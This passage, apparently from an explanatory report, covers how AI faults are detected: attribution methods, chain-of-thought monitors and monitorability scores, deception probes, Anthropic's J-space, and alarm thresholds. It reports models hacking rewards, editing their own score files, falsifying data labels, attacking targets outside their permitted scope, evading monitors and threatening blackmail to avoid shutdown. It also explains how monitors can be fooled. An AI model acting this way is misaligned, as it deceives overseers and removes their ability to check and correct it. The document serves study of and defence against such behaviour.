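This output is 0.1 above the average, and SHAP divides that difference among the inputs. It starts from the average output and fills in the actual values one at a time. Filling in x₁ raises the prediction from 2 to 2.4, and filling in x₂ then lowers it to 2.1, so the scores are +0.4 and −0.3. In a model that multiplies its inputs, the scores would depend on which value came first, so SHAP averages over every order. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 game theory rule for dividing what a group of players earns together.

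LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results. The model here is already a weighted sum, so the fit reproduces it and both weights are 1. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as one input changes. In this model, the gradient is 1 for both inputs, whatever their values, but SHAP scores also depend on how far each value is from its average.

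### Comparing attributions with a baseline

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) use SHAP scores to detect changes in how a model uses its inputs, without needing labelled outcomes. They calculate the scores for reference cases that the model did not train on and for a batch of new cases. They then train a simple classifier to tell from the scores alone whether a case is from the reference set or the new batch, and test it on further cases. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the model is using its inputs as before. If it does clearly better, the operators get an alarm, and the classifier's weights show which inputs account for the difference.

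Suppose the two inputs in the example swap ranges, so that x₁ now lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The outputs keep the same distribution between 1 and 3, so an output monitor can't detect the change. But the SHAP scores for x₁ move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and those for x₂ move just as far in the other direction. The classifier can therefore use the scores to separate old cases from new ones perfectly. It couldn't do this with gradients, because the gradient for each input is still 1.

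An input monitor would also have detected the swap. It does worse when a third input, x₃, rises and the model doesn't use x₃, because it raises an alarm although the model behaves as before. The SHAP score of an unused input is always 0, so the attribution monitor raises no alarm, as Mougan and colleagues confirmed with 50,000 simulated cases from before the change and 50,000 from after it. But if x₃ is the outdoor temperature and the operators approved a car only for driving above freezing, they need the input monitor's alarm.

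The relationship between inputs can also change while the distribution of each input stays the same. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two unrelated inputs, then gave those inputs a correlation of 0.2. Separate tests on each input found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same test on the SHAP scores did (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

The first author's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), compares the method with several alternatives. In one experiment, two inputs became increasingly correlated. In another, which used US income data, a social group missing from the training data made up a growing share of new cases. The table shows how closely each monitor's score followed the size of the change, where 1 is a perfect match.

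| What the monitor compares | Growing correlation | Growing new group |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| All inputs together, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Outputs, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Outputs, by distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Attributions did far better than inputs in the first experiment, but in the second, a simple test on each input did as well as attributions. The distance between outputs did almost as well as attributions in both experiments. The figures don't include recall, a false alarm rate or a detection delay.

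The stronger argument for attributions is that they help with diagnosis. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to other parts of the United States in 2018. Its attributions changed most in Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to that change, so operators alerted to it would know where to start looking.

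Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a concept shift without labelled outcomes. In the earlier example of the new microbe, neither the sepsis software nor its inputs change, so the attributions can't change. The method also misses faults already present in the baseline, such as the coin-collecting agent's tendency to ignore the coin. To find that fault, a person has to look at the attributions and judge whether they make sense.

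### The tag in the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the best-known fault of this kind. They examined two image classifiers that both recognised horses well on a standard test set. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the model layer by layer, dividing it among the parts of each layer in proportion to their contributions. The resulting heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for a neural network, but the lower left corner of the image for an older type of classifier. About one in five horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming the picture's source, a pattern nobody had noticed in the collection of 9,963 images.

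To test whether the tag mattered, the team then cut it out of horse photographs. This greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Researchers call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that the horse was responding to the questioner's facial expressions.

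Heatmaps also helped to expose reward hacking that could not be seen in an agent's score. A reinforcement-learning agent played a pinball video game better than people do, but the flippers had disappeared from its heatmaps. When the team watched the corresponding games, they found that the agent was nudging the virtual table to roll the ball back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

Because inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar ones, so a person only has to look at each group. It sorted the horse photographs into four groups, two of which relied on the tag. The program also revealed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make an image square. The team had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

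These were discoveries, since nobody had suspected the tag or the padding. But the tag was an easy case, because it was visible, confined to one corner, obviously irrelevant and common. Someone who looks at ten random horse photographs has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one photograph in 1,000 had a tag, the chance would be about 1%.

### Whether the map depends on the model

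A map can look convincing and still contain almost no information about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. The gradient of the small example model would pass this test, because replacing its weights of 1 and 1 with 0.3 and −1.2 changes the gradient to 0.3 and −1.2. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of properly trained networks.

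Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive parts of the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by pixel values, gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of its scores, but the outline of a bird stayed visible because the calculation includes the picture itself. An engineer could easily mistake that outline for evidence that the randomised network still recognised birds.

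According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. Researchers still use the checks, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights test to its own maps. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but the map may still highlight the wrong part of the image.

### Searching for a cue nobody suspects

Attributions gained a reputation for finding faults from cases like the horse tag and an earlier one, in which LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that reputation by deliberately planting faults in networks. They trained the networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, after giving the images of one class an irrelevant cue: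 a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

The next step was to score, from 0 to 1, how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the cue. These are the scores for images with the tag:

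| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they often highlighted it almost as strongly when the network did not. For dogs, the plain gradient even gave the higher score to the network that did not rely on the tag. An engineer who treated a bright tag as proof of a fault would therefore reject many sound networks. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur, even in images that contained it.

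The team compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on images without the cue, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. On the hand X-rays, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39) for three of the four methods, so comparing them could show a difference. But engineers rarely have a sound copy of their network for comparison, and a map of an image without a tag can't point to the tag. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

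Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These were the median ratings for a faulty classifier:

| Explanation shown | Not warned about possible cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
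| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only the group given both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, so someone must think of the tag before this method can test for it. Among people who had no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores were somewhat more cautious about the faulty classifier than about a sound one, which they gave a median rating of 4.

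### Whether people catch more errors

Explanations might still help users notice when a single answer from a system is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes this as an intended benefit, but recent evidence for it is mostly discouraging. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants assessed claims with advice from an AI system that explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. Participants rated the explanations as helpful, but the explanations made no significant difference to how much participants relied on wrong advice (p = 0.31). Participants reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%).

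*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was correct. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they did harm, because it combines their effect with that of the bias.

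Some results are better. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped participants recognise that an AI system was unreliable, and notes that people question a decision more when its visual and written explanations conflict. *Justified or Just Convincing?* says the record may be mixed because most explanations don't help the user verify the answer. If an explanation highlights a source tag instead of the horse, anyone can see the fault, but a clinician shown a highlighted patch of lung still has to decide whether the diagnosis is right. The participants in these studies were also judging individual answers, whereas engineers looking for a fault can change the input and run the system again.

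### Turning a suspicion into a test

Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers who suspect that a network relies on a visible cue to calculate attributions on inputs that contain the cue, for the class it is supposed to favour. Attributions can also highlight the cue in sound networks, so this result only justifies further investigation. The decisive test is to add or remove the cue and see whether the decision changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari image.

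Changing the input can expose a fault without an attribution, as moving the coin did with the coin-collecting agent. Attributions are useful before that step, because an engineer could move, remove or paste in thousands of things, and a heatmap can suggest which to try first. But the heatmap helps only if the cue appears in the cases someone examines and stands out on the map. A rare tag may never appear in those cases, and a background blur may be hard to notice on the map. Kieseberg and colleagues' claim therefore holds best for visible faults that somebody already suspects.

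## Reading a language model's reasoning and internal activity

Attributions can identify a tag in a photograph but not what a software agent was trying to do. Language models offer more direct evidence. Many write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and engineers with access to the network itself can also read its internal activity. Either the written reasoning or the internal activity could help with a case like the medical evacuation flight, where each tool call was permissible on its own.

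### Monitoring the chain of thought

Researchers call the reasoning text a chain of thought. A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads this text, often together with the first model's task and actions, and flags signs of misbehaviour. Operators can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine the run more closely.

In the payroll example, suppose the log doesn't show which data the agent requested from the database. If the agent first wrote "the file server refused, so I'll get the salaries from the database", a monitor could flag the plan before the query runs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes similar sentences from real models, such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". It cites research by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI as evidence that monitors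 can catch misbehaviour more effectively by reading a model's reasoning than by checking its actions alone.

About 40 researchers wrote the paper, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They give two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. The main reason is that models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so when a calculation has too many steps for those layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back later. The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, though this is only a tendency, and further training could change it.

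Developers usually reward reasoning models for the final answer and not for the reasoning, so training puts little direct pressure on a model to leave out incriminating sentences. That changes if developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, because, as *hacktrace* (2026) points out, training then alters the behaviour the monitor has to detect.

### Whether models state what influenced them

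Researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it, because they can't directly check whether a written reason is the real one. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when the researchers ask again and add that the user believes the answer is C. The hint probably influenced the new answer. The acknowledgement rate is the share of such cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

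In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how often models acknowledge hints that changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

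These rates also depend on how researchers classify the cases. Young classified the same cases in three ways and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two studies may come from the classification method alone. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a monitor that read only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their answers, but the answers may just be shorter and leave more out.

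An acknowledgement rate of 25% doesn't mean that a monitor would have a recall of 25%. Following a hint takes no planning, so a model can do it without writing anything down, whereas a long act of sabotage probably requires the model to write out its reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that written reasoning can also be useful when it is not a true account of the decision. If the payroll agent gave a false reason for using the database but mentioned that the file server had denied it access, the monitor would still have grounds to raise an alarm.

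### Measuring monitorability

For this reason researchers now also measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the record what the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of that model, uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In each test a model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what it did, and OpenAI compares the monitor's answer with a grader's label. The questions are of three types:

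- Intervention tests change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the model's answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask about a property of the result, such as whether a coding model cheated to get a high score.

OpenAI summarises the results in a score called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as sensitivity times specificity, which in the terms used here is

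g-mean² = recall × (1 − false alarm rate)

| Monitor (invented figures) | Recall | False alarm rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Catches most cases, with some false alarms | 60% | 10% | 0.54 |
| Catches nearly all, with few false alarms | 90% | 1% | 0.89 |

The score doesn't reward a monitor for flagging everything, but it doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is. The last row has the same rates as the detector in the opening example of 10,010 runs, where only about 8% of alarms were correct.

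Full tests of this kind require a lot of resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a less demanding substitute, in which a language model rates the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). These ratings describe only the text, so they don't show whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

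A better monitor helps only if the reasoning contains evidence of misbehavior. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained on faulty rewards that hacked the reward in at least 59% of coding tasks and at least 93% of tasks of two other kinds. The monitors mostly failed to identify the hacking. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised g-mean² by only 0.09 on intervention tests and 0.12 on tests of intent to exploit the reward. Monitors did better on coding tasks when the reasoning contained a draft of the solution, because they could check the draft against the task.

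### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the same day that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had tested three monitors, each with access to a different part of the record:

| What the monitor reads besides the task | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
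| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or nothing, and what it did write often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in three test environments but remained in two others. In one of those two, health questions came with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

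The improvement for the monitor that saw only actions is partly real, because Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often in two environments. In two others, Astra scored higher mainly because the monitor had misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores reflect the monitor's mistakes as well as the model's openness. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the monitor in these tests, and it may interpret reasoning in its own style more easily.

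The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the length of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that models have to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it. In separate tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and the model sometimes succeeded, mostly against monitors that could not see its actions.

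OpenAI released Astra anyway because its alignment tests showed the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags can fall because the model behaves better or because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. If the monitor's recall fell from 80% to 40% (invented figures), the number of correct flags would halve even if the model behaved as before.

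Tests that check the result directly don't have this problem. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning included statements that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting.

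### Useful now, or too fragile to rely on

Korbak and colleagues recommend using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods, but warn that it may not last. They name several threats, including more reinforcement learning, rewards that shape the reasoning itself, and new network designs that do more of their reasoning internally. They want developers to measure monitorability and consider it when making decisions about training and release, for instance by returning to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines.

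Tests of Astra show why people still want to read a model's reasoning. AISI found that Astra often attacked targets outside the permitted scope in simulated cybersecurity challenges. In a subset of runs where such attacks were especially likely, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time. The testers could not have told from its actions alone whether it had overlooked the limit or considered it and gone ahead. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, monitors with access to the reasoning also did substantially better than those limited to actions.

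Sceptics argue that models are becoming harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do what developers now use it for. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so they can do more reasoning before writing anything. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, but it doesn't yet know what did.

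OpenAI accepts part of the sceptics' case. It expects that further declines of this kind would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that the method can't yet support a robust safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One missing step is showing that models cannot cause catastrophes without written reasoning, which gets harder as they can do more without it.

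The two sides disagree mainly about how long the method will keep working. An alarm from a monitor is useful today because it can include the sentence that triggered it, which a person can check against the model's actions. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, especially if the reasoning was short or missing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the Astra results and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

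### Training a probe

One alternative is to read the network's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes this list and estimates whether some property holds, such as the answer being a lie.

To train a probe, engineers collect answers they have labelled as honest or lying. They run each answer through the model and record the numbers it computes at one layer, often at the last token. A training program then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. They then test the probe on answers not used in training.

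Here is an invented example with only two internal numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the four training answers, x₁ is higher for lies, while x₂ has the same average in both groups. Training might therefore settle on a weight of 10 for x₁, a weight of 0 for x₂ and a constant of −8:

score = 10x₁ + 0x₂ − 8

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

| Answer | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Probability of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
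| Honest | 0.2 | 0.5 | −6 | 0.2% |
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.9 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Lie | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Lie | 1.4 | 0.5 | 6 | 99.8% |

A new answer with x₁ = 1.1 scores 3, which gives a probability of 95%. The calculation takes so little compute that a probe can check every token as the model writes it.

The probe's weights apply only to the model it was trained on. Suppose the developers retrain the model and lies now raise x₂ instead of x₁. A lie with x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 1.3 scores −5, so the probe estimates a 0.7% chance of a lie. Nothing in its output shows the mistake, so the operators will find out only if they retest the probe on labelled answers from the new version.

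### Probes for deceptive answers

Probes often detect lies almost perfectly in laboratory tests. *Rift* (2026) tested one on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using honest and lying answers about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe could fit almost any labelling of so few answers, because it has more than a thousand activation values to work with for each one, so only results on unseen answers are good evidence that it works. When trained on one subject and tested on the other two, the probe scored every lie higher than every honest answer.

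The probe's AUC was 1. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. *Rift* warns that the lies it used shared a template across all three subjects, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than deception.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) supports this warning. At four model sizes, probes reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average AUC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles the probe had not seen. But Kumar's probes did not transfer well between subjects, so the perfect transfer in *Rift* may have come from its shared template.

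A probe with an AUC of 0.98 catches only about 72% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%, assuming the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. If lies are rare, most of its alarms will still be false.

Deception may also have no single internal signal. In Kumar's tests, a single direction in the model's activity (a fixed weighted sum of its activation values) reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that combined at least five directions consistently recovered the signal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried separate probes for 16 types of deception. The matching probe was among the three best for only half of the types, and some types set off many probes, which suggests the probes partly share a general signal of deceptive intent. Most of these results come from one layer of one model, Gemma 2 9B, and from English text. The paper leaves open whether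 such probes work on agents that plan and use tools.

All of these probes depend on someone knowing which training answers were deceptive. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, but those lies may produce different internal activity from lies told for other reasons. Labels for reward hacking have a similar problem. *hacktrace* describes earlier work that labelled text by whether a normal model or one that hacks had produced it, so a probe could learn to tell the models apart without learning to recognise a hack. *hacktrace* instead labels examples by what the code did, using hidden tests and a judge. This is closer to what operators want to detect, but it requires tests good enough to expose the hack.

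### Reading unspoken words

Anthropic has developed a method that needs no labelled examples of lies. *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Anthropic's Claude models, each linked to a word the model could later output. Anthropic calls this set the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

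The companion paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how the researchers find these patterns. At a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the activity would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 ordinary prompts, so that it reflects what the activity usually leads the model to say, not its use in one particular text. The result is a matrix J for each layer. To read a list of internal numbers h, they calculate

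word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own table for turning final activity into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. An invented example without the rescaling has two internal numbers, 2 and 1. If J and W together give "spider" weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. If they give "ant" weights of 0.2 and 0.5, its score is 0.9. With only these two words, softmax gives "spider" a share of 73% and "ant" 27%.

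Experiments show that the model uses these patterns. When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranked highly inside the network, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed all the J-space contents, Claude still wrote fluently, but its success at reasoning over several steps fell to nearly zero.

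Anthropic also reports that, during an audit before release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance and instead edited the file that held its score. The word "manipulation" was active internally as the model typed the false values. In another case, researchers had trained a model to write sabotaged code. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" were active internally, even when its output looked unremarkable. An unmodified model showed nothing similar.

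The method can also show that a model passed a test for the wrong reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario where it could have used an executive's affair to prevent its shutdown. But internal patterns associated with "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the scenario's emails. After the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

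An alarm for suspicious words isn't enough, because someone has to work out from the context what each word means. "Fake" was active in the sabotaging model, but also in Sonnet 4.5 when it recognised a staged scenario, and in Claude when it read search results planted to manipulate it. In the last case, the word was a sign that the model had noticed an attack. These are individual cases, some from models with planted faults, so they don't establish a recall or a false alarm rate.

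Anthropic estimates that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and can hold a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude named the wrong language but kept writing fluent Spanish, so much of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. The method also covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Because J is calculated from one model's own weights, engineers have to recalculate it for each new model. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

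## Testing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

Individual successes, like those with the J-space, show that a detector can work, but operators also need to know what share of failures it catches and how many false alarms they will have to review. This is hard to measure when real failures are rare.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Imagine an organisation whose agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them out of bounds. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so each day brings

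10 × 0.9 = 9 real alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. At five minutes each, the day's alarms take about 84 hours to review, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people.

Perfect recall would add only one real alarm and leave all the false ones, whereas cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would raise the share of real alarms to about 8%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. Medical screening has the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of mammograms that detect 80% of breast cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have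 it.

Reviewers make mistakes too, especially after long hours of false alarms. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones. Research cited in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) found that people get worse at spotting a signal as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the real alarms they see (an invented figure), overall recall falls from 90% to 72%.

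### Adding a second check

The organisation could run a second automatic check on the alarms before a person sees them. If this check forwards 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms remain, and reviewing them takes an hour and a half. However, overall recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

The second check can be slow and use a lot of computation, because it handles only about 1,000 actions a day instead of a million. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which runs a light check on all traffic to its models and a heavier analysis only on what that check flags. This cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

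When a second check reviews the alarms raised by a first, its false alarm rate on ordinary actions may not hold for the actions the first check wrongly flagged. Suppose the second check wrongly flags 1% of ordinary actions in testing. If the two checks make mistakes independently, it will also pass on 1% of the first check's false alarms. But both may react to the same unusual but legitimate actions, such as an administrator deleting thousands of old files, so the second check may pass on more than 1%.

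| First check's false alarms that the second passes on | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 45% | 1.5 hours |
| 10% | 100 | 7% | 9 hours |
| 50% | 500 | 1.6% | 42 hours |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.8% | 84 hours |

Every row is consistent with the engineers' test. One per cent of a million actions is 10,000, and those 10,000 could include all of the first check's false alarms.

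Operators can also let any single check block an action. A harmful action then gets through only if every check misses it, so the combination works better when the checks miss different actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much the checks' misses overlapped on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges.

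| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

layers = ln(share missed by both) / ln(typical share missed by one)

The typical share is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. The two judges together amount to 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge amount to about 2.1. Adding a second judge therefore helped much less than its own accuracy suggested. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

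Nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the checks, but an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules and judges were also nearly independent of each other, but less so on a third party's data, where every check missed most cases.

Giving monitors different evidence may work better than adding more monitors that read the same text. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) tests this on payment approvals. When each monitor reads a different source, a forged document fools only the monitor that reads it, and the others can still catch the fraud.

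### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors give each action a score, and the operators choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The next table shows the organisation's options, assuming that the scores of normal and out-of-bounds actions follow bell curves of equal width.

| False alarm rate | Recall | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 9.8 | 10,000 | 834 hours |
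| 0.1% | 90% | 9.0 | 1,000 | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 74% | 7.4 | 100 | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 54% | 5.4 | 10 | 1.3 hours |

One reviewer working eight hours a day can handle 96 alarms, so an organisation with one reviewer needs a false alarm rate just under 0.01%. At that rate, it would miss between two and three out-of-bounds actions a day instead of one.

A threshold that is too low can also delay the response. If the lone reviewer receives 1,009 alarms on the first day, 913 are still waiting that evening, and clearing them would take another nine and a half days. Detectors that accumulate evidence, such as CUSUM, raise the alarm sooner at a lower threshold, but that doesn't help if the alarm then waits days for review.

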